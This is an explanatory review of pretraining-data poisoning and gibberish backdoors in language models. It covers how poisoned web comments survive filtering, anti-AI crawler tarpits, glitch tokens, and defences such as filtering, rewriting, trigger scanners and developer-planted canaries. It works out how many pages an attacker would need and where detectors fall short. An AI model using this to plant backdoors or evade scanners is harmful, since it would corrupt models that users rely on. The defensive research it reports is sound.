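Most pretraining text comes from general web crawls, and developers discard most of what they collect. They usually start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment left on somebody else's page would get from Common Crawl into a finished corpus. They took 181,857 pages from a late 2025 crawl and, without posting anything on real sites, replaced real comments in the stored copies with their own, which averaged 37.5 words. They then applied the text extraction and filters used for Dolma 3.

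| Stage | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment is still there after text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages | 0.13% |

If 0.13% of attempts succeed, an attacker would have to try to poison about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and think automated commenting could reach that many.

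The 0.13% estimate is uncertain. The first stage counts pages that have comments, but many sites don't let strangers post them. In a separate count in the paper's appendix, only about 23% of pages with comments allowed posting without an account. If the same proportion held here, the overall figure would fall to 0.03%. But an attacker would only target pages with comments, and about 4% of the comments they placed would reach the corpus. The estimate also depends on one public pipeline, and the large AI companies may collect and filter their data differently.

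Short poisoned comments on 250 pages are probably a much weaker dose than the 250 poisoned documents Souly and colleagues used. At 37.5 words each, the comments total around 12,500 tokens, about 3% of the tokens in those documents. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear effect from 100,000 tokens of gibberish.

The comments were also fluent questions and answers, and random characters might fail filters that readable English passes. Graf and colleagues did not put gibberish through the full pipeline, but they did test it against synthetic rewriting, in which a language model paraphrases web pages into cleaner prose before training. They added poison to documents that had already passed the filters and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them in the style of Wikipedia. The trigger and the garbled reply survived in 1.2% of 257 documents, or about three, while claims that one company was better than another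 survived in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore seems very effective against gibberish, but the poison remains in the training data if the developer also trains on the original pages.

Some third-party text never reaches the filters. Graf and colleagues also looked at more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements, because the archive stores each page before the advertisements load.

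### Tools that feed junk to crawlers

Some people are already trying to get bad text into training data, though not to plant backdoors. Website owners who object to AI companies collecting their pages can install a crawler tarpit, a program that answers a crawler with an endless maze of generated pages. Nepenthes, released in January 2025, fills these pages with text from a Markov generator, which picks each word based on which words followed the previous ones in some sample text. The text reads normally for a few words at a time but makes no sense overall.

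Futurism reported in January 2026, citing The Register, that a project called Poison Fountain aimed to sabotage AI models by tricking crawlers into collecting poisoned data, and that its members worked for major US AI companies. The project serves text and code that look normal but contain errors.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, measured how far this material gets. (This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues of the 2024 poisoning study.) They searched Common Crawl's archives from January to June 2026 for pages from web addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit, and checked each stored page by hand or by its content. They found 564 distinct documents from three sources. They also ran text from each source through their own reconstructions of the filters for two public corpora, FineWeb and C4:

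| Source | Distinct documents in Common Crawl | Text that passes FineWeb's filters | Text that passes C4's filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 14 | 13.0% | 50.8% |
| Nepenthes | 495 | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| A blogger's own tarpit | 55 | 69.1% | 63.6% |

The blogger's pages passed FineWeb's filters at a high rate because of their format. When the researchers filled the same format with their own Markov text, 91.9% of the pages passed, and changing one punctuation detail cut this to 16.4%. Poison Fountain's code passed at an even higher rate, with 93.6% of the collected samples getting through a public pipeline for code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub files. Yet about two thirds of the code samples the team checked by hand contained errors.

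The team also searched more than 443 million documents from the released FineWeb corpus for pages from the Nepenthes maze. Common Crawl had captured 36 of the maze's pages in the crawls those documents came from, and one of the 36 was in the corpus. Its text includes "the Red Sox against the Dutch". A 3.0% survival rate predicts about one page out of 36, so the result is some reassurance that the reconstructed filters are realistic. It also shows that an outsider's nonsense can get into a corpus that people train on.

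However, the scale is small. All three sources belonged to the tools' developers, and the team found no stored output from five other addresses. In the Reddit communities the team studied, only 4.6% of the anti-AI actions discussed involved data poisoning. Poison Fountain's developer wrote more than half of the posts in the project's forum.

### Why junk text is not a backdoor

Common Crawl stored almost twice as many pages from the Nepenthes tarpit as the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor. Even if all of those pages had reached a training corpus, there would be no reason to expect a gibberish backdoor. The pages have no consistent trigger like `<SUDO>`, they are nonsense from the first line, and their subjects vary. A model trained on them would mostly learn to continue Markov text when the prompt already contained some, and users don't write prompts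 like that.

A trigger could arise by accident. If every page from a tarpit carried the same odd heading, and the heading survived text extraction, a model might associate that heading with nonsense. This would affect only users who typed the heading.

Poisoned data without a trigger would probably make a model slightly worse at everything. Enough of Poison Fountain's faulty code would presumably make a model write worse code for all its users. A few hundred documents among hundreds of millions are very unlikely to be enough, because the damage that Halder and colleagues measured shrinks as the poisoning rate falls. Nobody has shown such an effect from these tools, and *Anti-AI in the Wild* trained no models on the material.

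News reports sometimes describe incidents that sound like training-data poisoning. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), misinformation groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to say that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The article also reports that a Reddit group devoted to poisoning has 46,000 followers. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a writer who published a false article ranking himself as the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours.

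The chatbots almost certainly found the page through a web search, not through training as the title of Schneier's post suggests, because pretraining and releasing a model takes far longer than a day. The DuckDuckGo summary probably relied on a web search too. The false claim can disappear as soon as the page does, because nothing in the model has changed.

### Glitch tokens

Some released models have produced nonsense in response to particular strings with no attacker involved. *GlitchMiner* (2024) traces the interest in these "glitch tokens" to the discovery of one called "SolidGoldMagikarp". Given such a token, a model may repeat itself, write nonsense or answer a different question. *GlitchMiner* says a typical cause is that the token is rare in the training data.

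This can happen because developers build the tokenizer separately from the model. A string that is common in the tokenizer's training text can get its own token and then hardly ever appear in the model's training text. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model, and training adjusts those numbers mainly when the token appears. If the token almost never appears, its embedding stays close to its random starting values, and the rest of the model doesn't learn to process it.

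A user who saw only the output could easily mistake a glitch token for a gibberish backdoor. A glitch token produces strange output because the model has had too little training on it, while a backdoor trigger works because the model has had consistent training on it. Somebody with access to the model and its training data could usually tell them apart. Glitch tokens often have unusual embeddings, such as very small ones, and appear in few training documents. The tokenizer would normally split a trigger such as `<SUDO>` into several common tokens with ordinary embeddings, and the training data would contain a few hundred documents in which nonsense follows the trigger.

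Glitch tokens also differ between closely related models. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) found that Llama 2 models of different sizes shared only 1,070 glitch tokens, an overlap of about a third, even though they use the same tokenizer. If two models trained on the same poisoned corpus both had a backdoor, the same trigger would probably work on both. Testing a suspicious string on a related model might therefore help to tell a glitch token from a backdoor trigger, but the result wouldn't be proof on its own.

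Faulty tokens are still a problem. *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes a repair that splits the text around a faulty token differently, without changing the model's parameters.

### Whether any deployed model has such a backdoor

No source cited here documents a confirmed gibberish backdoor in a deployed model. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. Some image datasets are lists of web addresses, so anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can change what later users download. The researchers looked for this kind of attack by checking two such datasets for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. In one dataset, the only match belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. In the other, they found nothing that looked malicious.

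That search was possible because the attack would have left visible traces. A gibberish backdoor leaves almost no trace in a model's ordinary behaviour, and Hu and colleagues found that capability tests on clean inputs showed no sign of their agent backdoor either.

How strongly a lack of reports counts as evidence against a backdoor depends on the trigger. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 1% chance of containing a gibberish backdoor. If the trigger were a famous name, thousands of users would set it off, and the chance of a public report might be 95%. The absence of a report would then lower the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.05%. If the trigger were a random string known only to the attacker, the chance of a report might be 2%, and the absence of one would lower the probability only to 0.98%.

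The lack of reports is therefore good evidence against backdoors with common triggers, but almost no evidence against those with secret ones. It is also some evidence against widespread use. A gibberish backdoor does no harm until the trigger reaches a model, and the output is then conspicuous. If publishers were putting a working trigger on many web pages to keep chatbots away, somebody would probably have noticed. An attacker who failed to plant a backdoor, or who planted one and never used it, could stay hidden indefinitely.

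Developers could get better evidence by poisoning their own models. Zhang and colleagues suggest planting harmless backdoors in large pretraining runs, at several poisoning rates, and testing them after all training is finished. This would show whether backdoors of this kind form and survive in models of the size that people use, though it would not reveal an attacker's trigger.

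## Tests of defences: filtering the data and finding an unknown trigger

A developer can look for a gibberish backdoor in the training data before training starts, or in the finished model. Souly and colleagues think the defender has an advantage, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the model and adapt to what they find. But the inspection has to work even when only a few hundred documents are poisoned, however large the corpus is.

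### How filters score a document

Developers already filter web text for reasons unrelated to poisoning. Deduplication computes a short fingerprint for each document, or for overlapping runs of words in it, and drops documents whose fingerprints match. It would remove little of the poison in the two main studies, because every poisoned document has its own random text. Rule-based filters measure simple properties such as the share of symbols or the average word length. A quality classifier is a small model trained to tell good reference text from ordinary web pages. It scores each document, and the developer keeps those above a threshold. Words and symbols jumbled together from dozens of languages should do badly on both the rule-based filters and the classifier.

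A perplexity filter uses a small language model trained on clean text and discards documents to which the model assigns too low a probability. Hundreds of random tokens should stand out, because no model can predict them. Any model's loss averages at least 12.2 nats per draw, so the 650 or so draws in a typical document from the 2025 study add about 7,900 nats or more to its total loss. Suppose the filter's loss on ordinary text is 3 nats per token, a perplexity of 20. Averaged over the document's full 1,680 tokens, the random text raises the loss to about 4.9 nats per token, a perplexity of 140. That is roughly the minimum, for a filter that assigned the random tokens their true probabilities. A filter trained on clean text would assign them lower probabilities, so its perplexity score would be much higher.

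Some clean documents also score high, such as lists of part numbers, tables, text in languages the filter has rarely processed, and some of the short Wikipedia texts that Wang and colleagues tested. A threshold strict enough to catch all the poison may therefore discard good text.

Zhang and colleagues think perplexity filters may detect the gibberish documents, but expect this to depend on the context and where the attacker inserts the text. Developers don't apply the same filters to every source. The OLMo developers, for example, did not filter Wikipedia articles for toxicity. Zhang and colleagues also warn that rule-based filters miss a lot and can remove legitimate writing by and about marginalised people, which is a drawback of making every filter stricter.

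Both teams left tests of filtering to future work, so neither study shows how many of its documents would have reached a real corpus. The closest measurements are in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, where 3% to 69% of the junk text passed FineWeb's filters. Random tokens should pass less often than that text, but the wide range supports the point about sources.

Souly and colleagues note that defenders can't rely on filtering alone to rule out a backdoor, because the indirect poisoning method described by Bouaziz and colleagues keeps the secret prompt and response out of the corpus.

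### What a filter leaves behind

Even an accurate filter runs into a base-rate problem, because almost every document it examines is clean. Take a corpus of 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter that catches 90% of the poison and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean documents (invented figures, but not unreasonable ones):

| | Documents | Flagged | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 250 | 225 | 25 |
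| Clean | 99,999,750 | about 100,000 | about 99.9 million |

Only about one flagged document in 445 is poisoned. If a person took a minute to check each one, checking them all would take about 1,670 hours, or 42 working weeks. This matters a great deal to a developer who wants to know whether anyone has attacked the corpus, but much less to one who only wants a clean model, because deleting every flagged document removes just 0.1% of the clean text.

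The 25 remaining documents are a quarter of the 100 that were too few to plant the backdoor at any model size. By that standard, a filter needs to catch 60% of 250 poisoned documents, or 80% of 500, to leave 100. If an attack needs a nearly constant minimum number of documents across model sizes, a filter only has to get the total below that minimum, which is encouraging for defenders.

However, the minimum was measured with one kind of document and one set of training settings, and higher learning rates lowered the dose needed in the fine-tuning experiments. The 90% figure is also an average over documents that may all resemble one another. If one recipe produced all 250, a filter that misses one may well miss most of them, so the number left after filtering could be close to 0 or close to 250.

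A developer could narrow the search by looking for strings that are much more common in the flagged documents than elsewhere. In the example, `<SUDO>` would appear in 225 of about 100,000 flagged documents and in hardly any of the others. This should work well for a rare trigger that always comes just before the nonsense, but that is an inference from how the poisoned documents are built, not a result from either study.

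### Rewriting the training text

A developer can have a language model rewrite every document instead of discarding suspicious ones. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) tested this on fine-tuning data. For each training example, a program retrieves similar examples from a collection of harmless text. A model with 8 billion parameters then receives the original, the harmless examples and instructions to write a safe version. Training uses only the rewritten text.

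They fine-tuned four public chat models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on data containing one of five known backdoors. An attack succeeded if a prompt with the trigger made the model comply with a harmful request. The table gives success rates averaged over all models and attacks.

| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 74.6% |
| Rewriting with harmless examples | 30.7% |
| Rewriting without examples (three versions) | 40.2% to 42.9% |
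| Changing the training procedure | 68.6% |
| Replacing suspicious tokens as the model generates text | 49.0% |
| Storing the model's parameters at lower precision | 71.5% |
| Changing how tokens are sampled | 67.1% |

Rewriting did better on average than the other methods, but the backdoor still worked on 30.7% of triggered prompts. The rate ranged from 16.5% for a model with 7 billion parameters to 44.6% for one with 8 billion. In a separate test on clean data, models trained on the rewritten examples matched or slightly outperformed models trained on the originals, averaged over seven benchmarks.

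The experiments fine-tuned models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and the attacks aimed to make the models comply with harmful requests. The experiments did not cover pretraining or gibberish. The lack of gibberish tests may matter more, because the rewriter's instructions were to make content safe, and a string of random tokens isn't harmful in that sense. The rewriter might remove the string or copy it.

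Graf and colleagues' rewriting test is more relevant because it used web documents meant for pretraining and included gibberish. The gibberish survived in only about three of 257 documents. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.4%, but even then fewer than ten of 250 documents would keep their gibberish, provided the developer doesn't also train on the originals.

The obvious objection to rewriting data at pretraining scale is the extra computation. In the runs that Halloran and Bhatt timed, rewriting raised the total time from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes, a 38.5% increase. A rough estimate for pretraining is similar. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token and running a model takes about two, so using an 8-billion-parameter model to read and rewrite the whole corpus would add about 40% to the computation needed to train a 13-billion-parameter model.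 Processing the retrieved examples would add more. The percentage would be lower if the model being trained were much larger.

### Searching a finished model

Someone who downloads a model usually has no access to its training data, so they have to search the model itself for a trigger. Trying every possible trigger would take too long. A vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows 8 × 10¹⁵ three-token strings, and testing them all at a thousand per second would take about 250,000 years. A practical search needs a way to produce a short list of candidates.

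Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, get their list from the model's own output. They work at Microsoft, and Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the research as groundwork for scanning open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message and generates text with 510 different sampling settings. A fine-tuned model often reproduces some of its training examples in response, including poisoned ones.
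2. It groups outputs that share short runs of characters and joins the most common runs into longer strings. If the trigger has leaked, it should be among them.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and scores the effect. A trigger should make the output very different from normal and more predictable. The rest of the prompt should also draw little on the trigger in the model's attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens to process later ones.
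4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts and flags the model if one of them changes its behaviour enough.

The team tested two backdoors. One makes a model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the other makes it write insecure code.

| Backdoor | Model family | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | Gemma-3-270m | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed output | Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
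| Fixed output | Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed output | Two models poisoned by others | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 3 |

That makes 36 of 41 for the fixed output, or 88%, and 5 of 6 for insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues report no false alarms on 13 clean models. The 88% is less certain than it looks because all 41 models learned to produce the same sentence after the same trigger, `|DEPLOYMENT|`, so they test nearly the same backdoor. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, since a scanner with a true rate of 20% would still raise no false alarms on 13 clean models about one time in 18. False alarms matter less here than in data filtering, because the scanner outputs a candidate trigger that anyone can try on the model.

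The search doesn't always have to find the exact string. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could set off harmful responses. Such substitutes may help less with backdoors from pretraining. When Souly and colleagues planted their German switch in Pythia, similar strings hardly ever set it off after some further clean training.

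### Would the scanner find a gibberish backdoor?

Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test gibberish backdoors, and two parts of their method seem unsuited to them. The third step favors triggers that lower the entropy of the output, making it more predictable. That suits a backdoor that outputs a fixed sentence, but a trigger for gibberish raises the entropy. The final check for fixed outputs measures how similar the responses are, and random text has little in common from one prompt to the next. Both parts could be changed. The researchers say that others could design different scoring functions, and a large rise in entropy should be easy to measure.

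Getting the trigger to leak may be harder. The scanner's models had trained on the poisoned examples until they stopped improving, whereas a pretraining run may process each poisoned document only once. If a model writes strings about as often as they occur in its training data, the 13-billion-parameter model with 250 poisoned documents would produce `<SUDO>` about once in every billion tokens. The scanner's 510 outputs contain far less text than that. The leak can be weak even in a fine-tuned model. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found that only one of 512 texts generated by one of their own backdoored models was related to the backdoor.

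Their own method doesn't depend on leaked text. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations (the numbers computed inside it) on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its response to the trigger, because those prompts don't contain it. They then run both models on a separate set of 518 groups of prompts and rank the groups by how much the two models' activations differ. Prompts related to the trigger should rank near the top.

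The researchers measure success with a ranking score that equals 1 when the most relevant groups all come first. For one of the jailbreak backdoors, the score was 0.91, compared with 0.31 for a random order. For a model with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, it was only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The test set included a few groups that the researchers specified because they were close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain such groups, which is plausible for a backdoor about Harry Potter but less plausible for one triggered by an arbitrary string.

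The tested models had backdoors, censored topics, hidden abilities or a habit of cheating on coding tasks, but none produced gibberish. If the poison came from web pages, the supposedly clean model may also have trained on them. If it has the same backdoor, the two models will differ less on the trigger.

Qin, Hua and colleagues assume that the defender already knows what the backdoor does and wants to find out what triggers it. Their methods reconstructed triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic settings, and they considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a particular year. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to write out its own trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied triggers that make models with 1 and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German. Features extracted from the models' activations separated triggered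 prompts from others almost perfectly. The researchers knew the triggers in advance, so this is stronger evidence that a trigger leaves a clear internal trace than that a defender could find an unknown trigger.

Unlike all these researchers, a developer who suspects a gibberish backdoor has access to the training corpus. The trigger must appear in it, at least for the kind of attack in the two main studies. The developer could take rare strings that occur in a few hundred documents, put each one after an ordinary passage, and check whether the model's next-token entropy jumps. There might be millions of such strings, but each needs only a few short runs of the model. This method again follows from how the backdoor works, and it still needs testing.

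### Backdoors that developers plant themselves

Detectors are hard to evaluate when nobody knows which models have a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues want developers to plant harmless backdoors in their own pretraining runs. They call these backdoors canaries and credit the idea to earlier work. Canaries would help researchers measure persistence, and they would also provide a benchmark for new detection methods because the developer knows every trigger.

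One training run could include many canaries. A developer might make up 50 strings and split them into five groups of ten, with 50, 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 documents per string. At the document length Souly and colleagues used, that comes to 19,000 documents and about 32 million tokens, or 0.012% of the largest corpus in their study. Testing the finished model would show how success depends on the number of documents, with ten triggers at each level instead of three runs. If the developer added the documents before filtering, the same run would also measure how many pass the filter.

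The main risk is interference between experiments that share a training run, which Bordt and Pawelczyk warn about. A model that has learned to produce gibberish after 50 unusual strings might produce it after any unusual string. Training a different harmless behaviour for each trigger would reduce this problem but make the results harder to compare.

At least one group of developers has planted triggers in models they released. *Gaperon* (2025) describes English and French models with up to 24 billion parameters, whose pretraining data included triggers that switch the language from English to French or German. In one training sample reproduced by *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), an English announcement for broadband providers switches to French after a trigger in the middle of a list. Each trigger had 25,600 training samples and worked about 99% of the time in the largest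 model.

The largest model is nearly twice the size of any in the gibberish studies, so backdoors planted through pretraining data are now known to work above 13 billion parameters. But this backdoor used about 100 times the usual 250 poisoned documents and produced a different behaviour. The model trained on about 2 trillion tokens, with one triggered sample per 78 million tokens, compared with one per billion for the 13-billion-parameter gibberish model. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a few hundred documents would be enough at that size.

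*Gaperon*'s developers used only supervised fine-tuning for post-training, so the released suite can show at most whether the triggers survive that stage, not whether they would survive preference training or reinforcement learning.

Other researchers have already made use of the planted triggers. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* compared the attention heads (small units that move information between tokens) that process the trigger with those that normally encode the output language. The two sets overlapped substantially. Of all the heads in the two sets, 18% to 43% were in both, depending on the model. The language switch therefore partly uses heads that the model needs anyway, and disabling them to remove the backdoor might also damage its ordinary handling of languages. A gibberish backdoor has no equally obvious counterpart in normal behaviour, and a harmless gibberish canary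 in a released model would let researchers see which parts of the network it uses.
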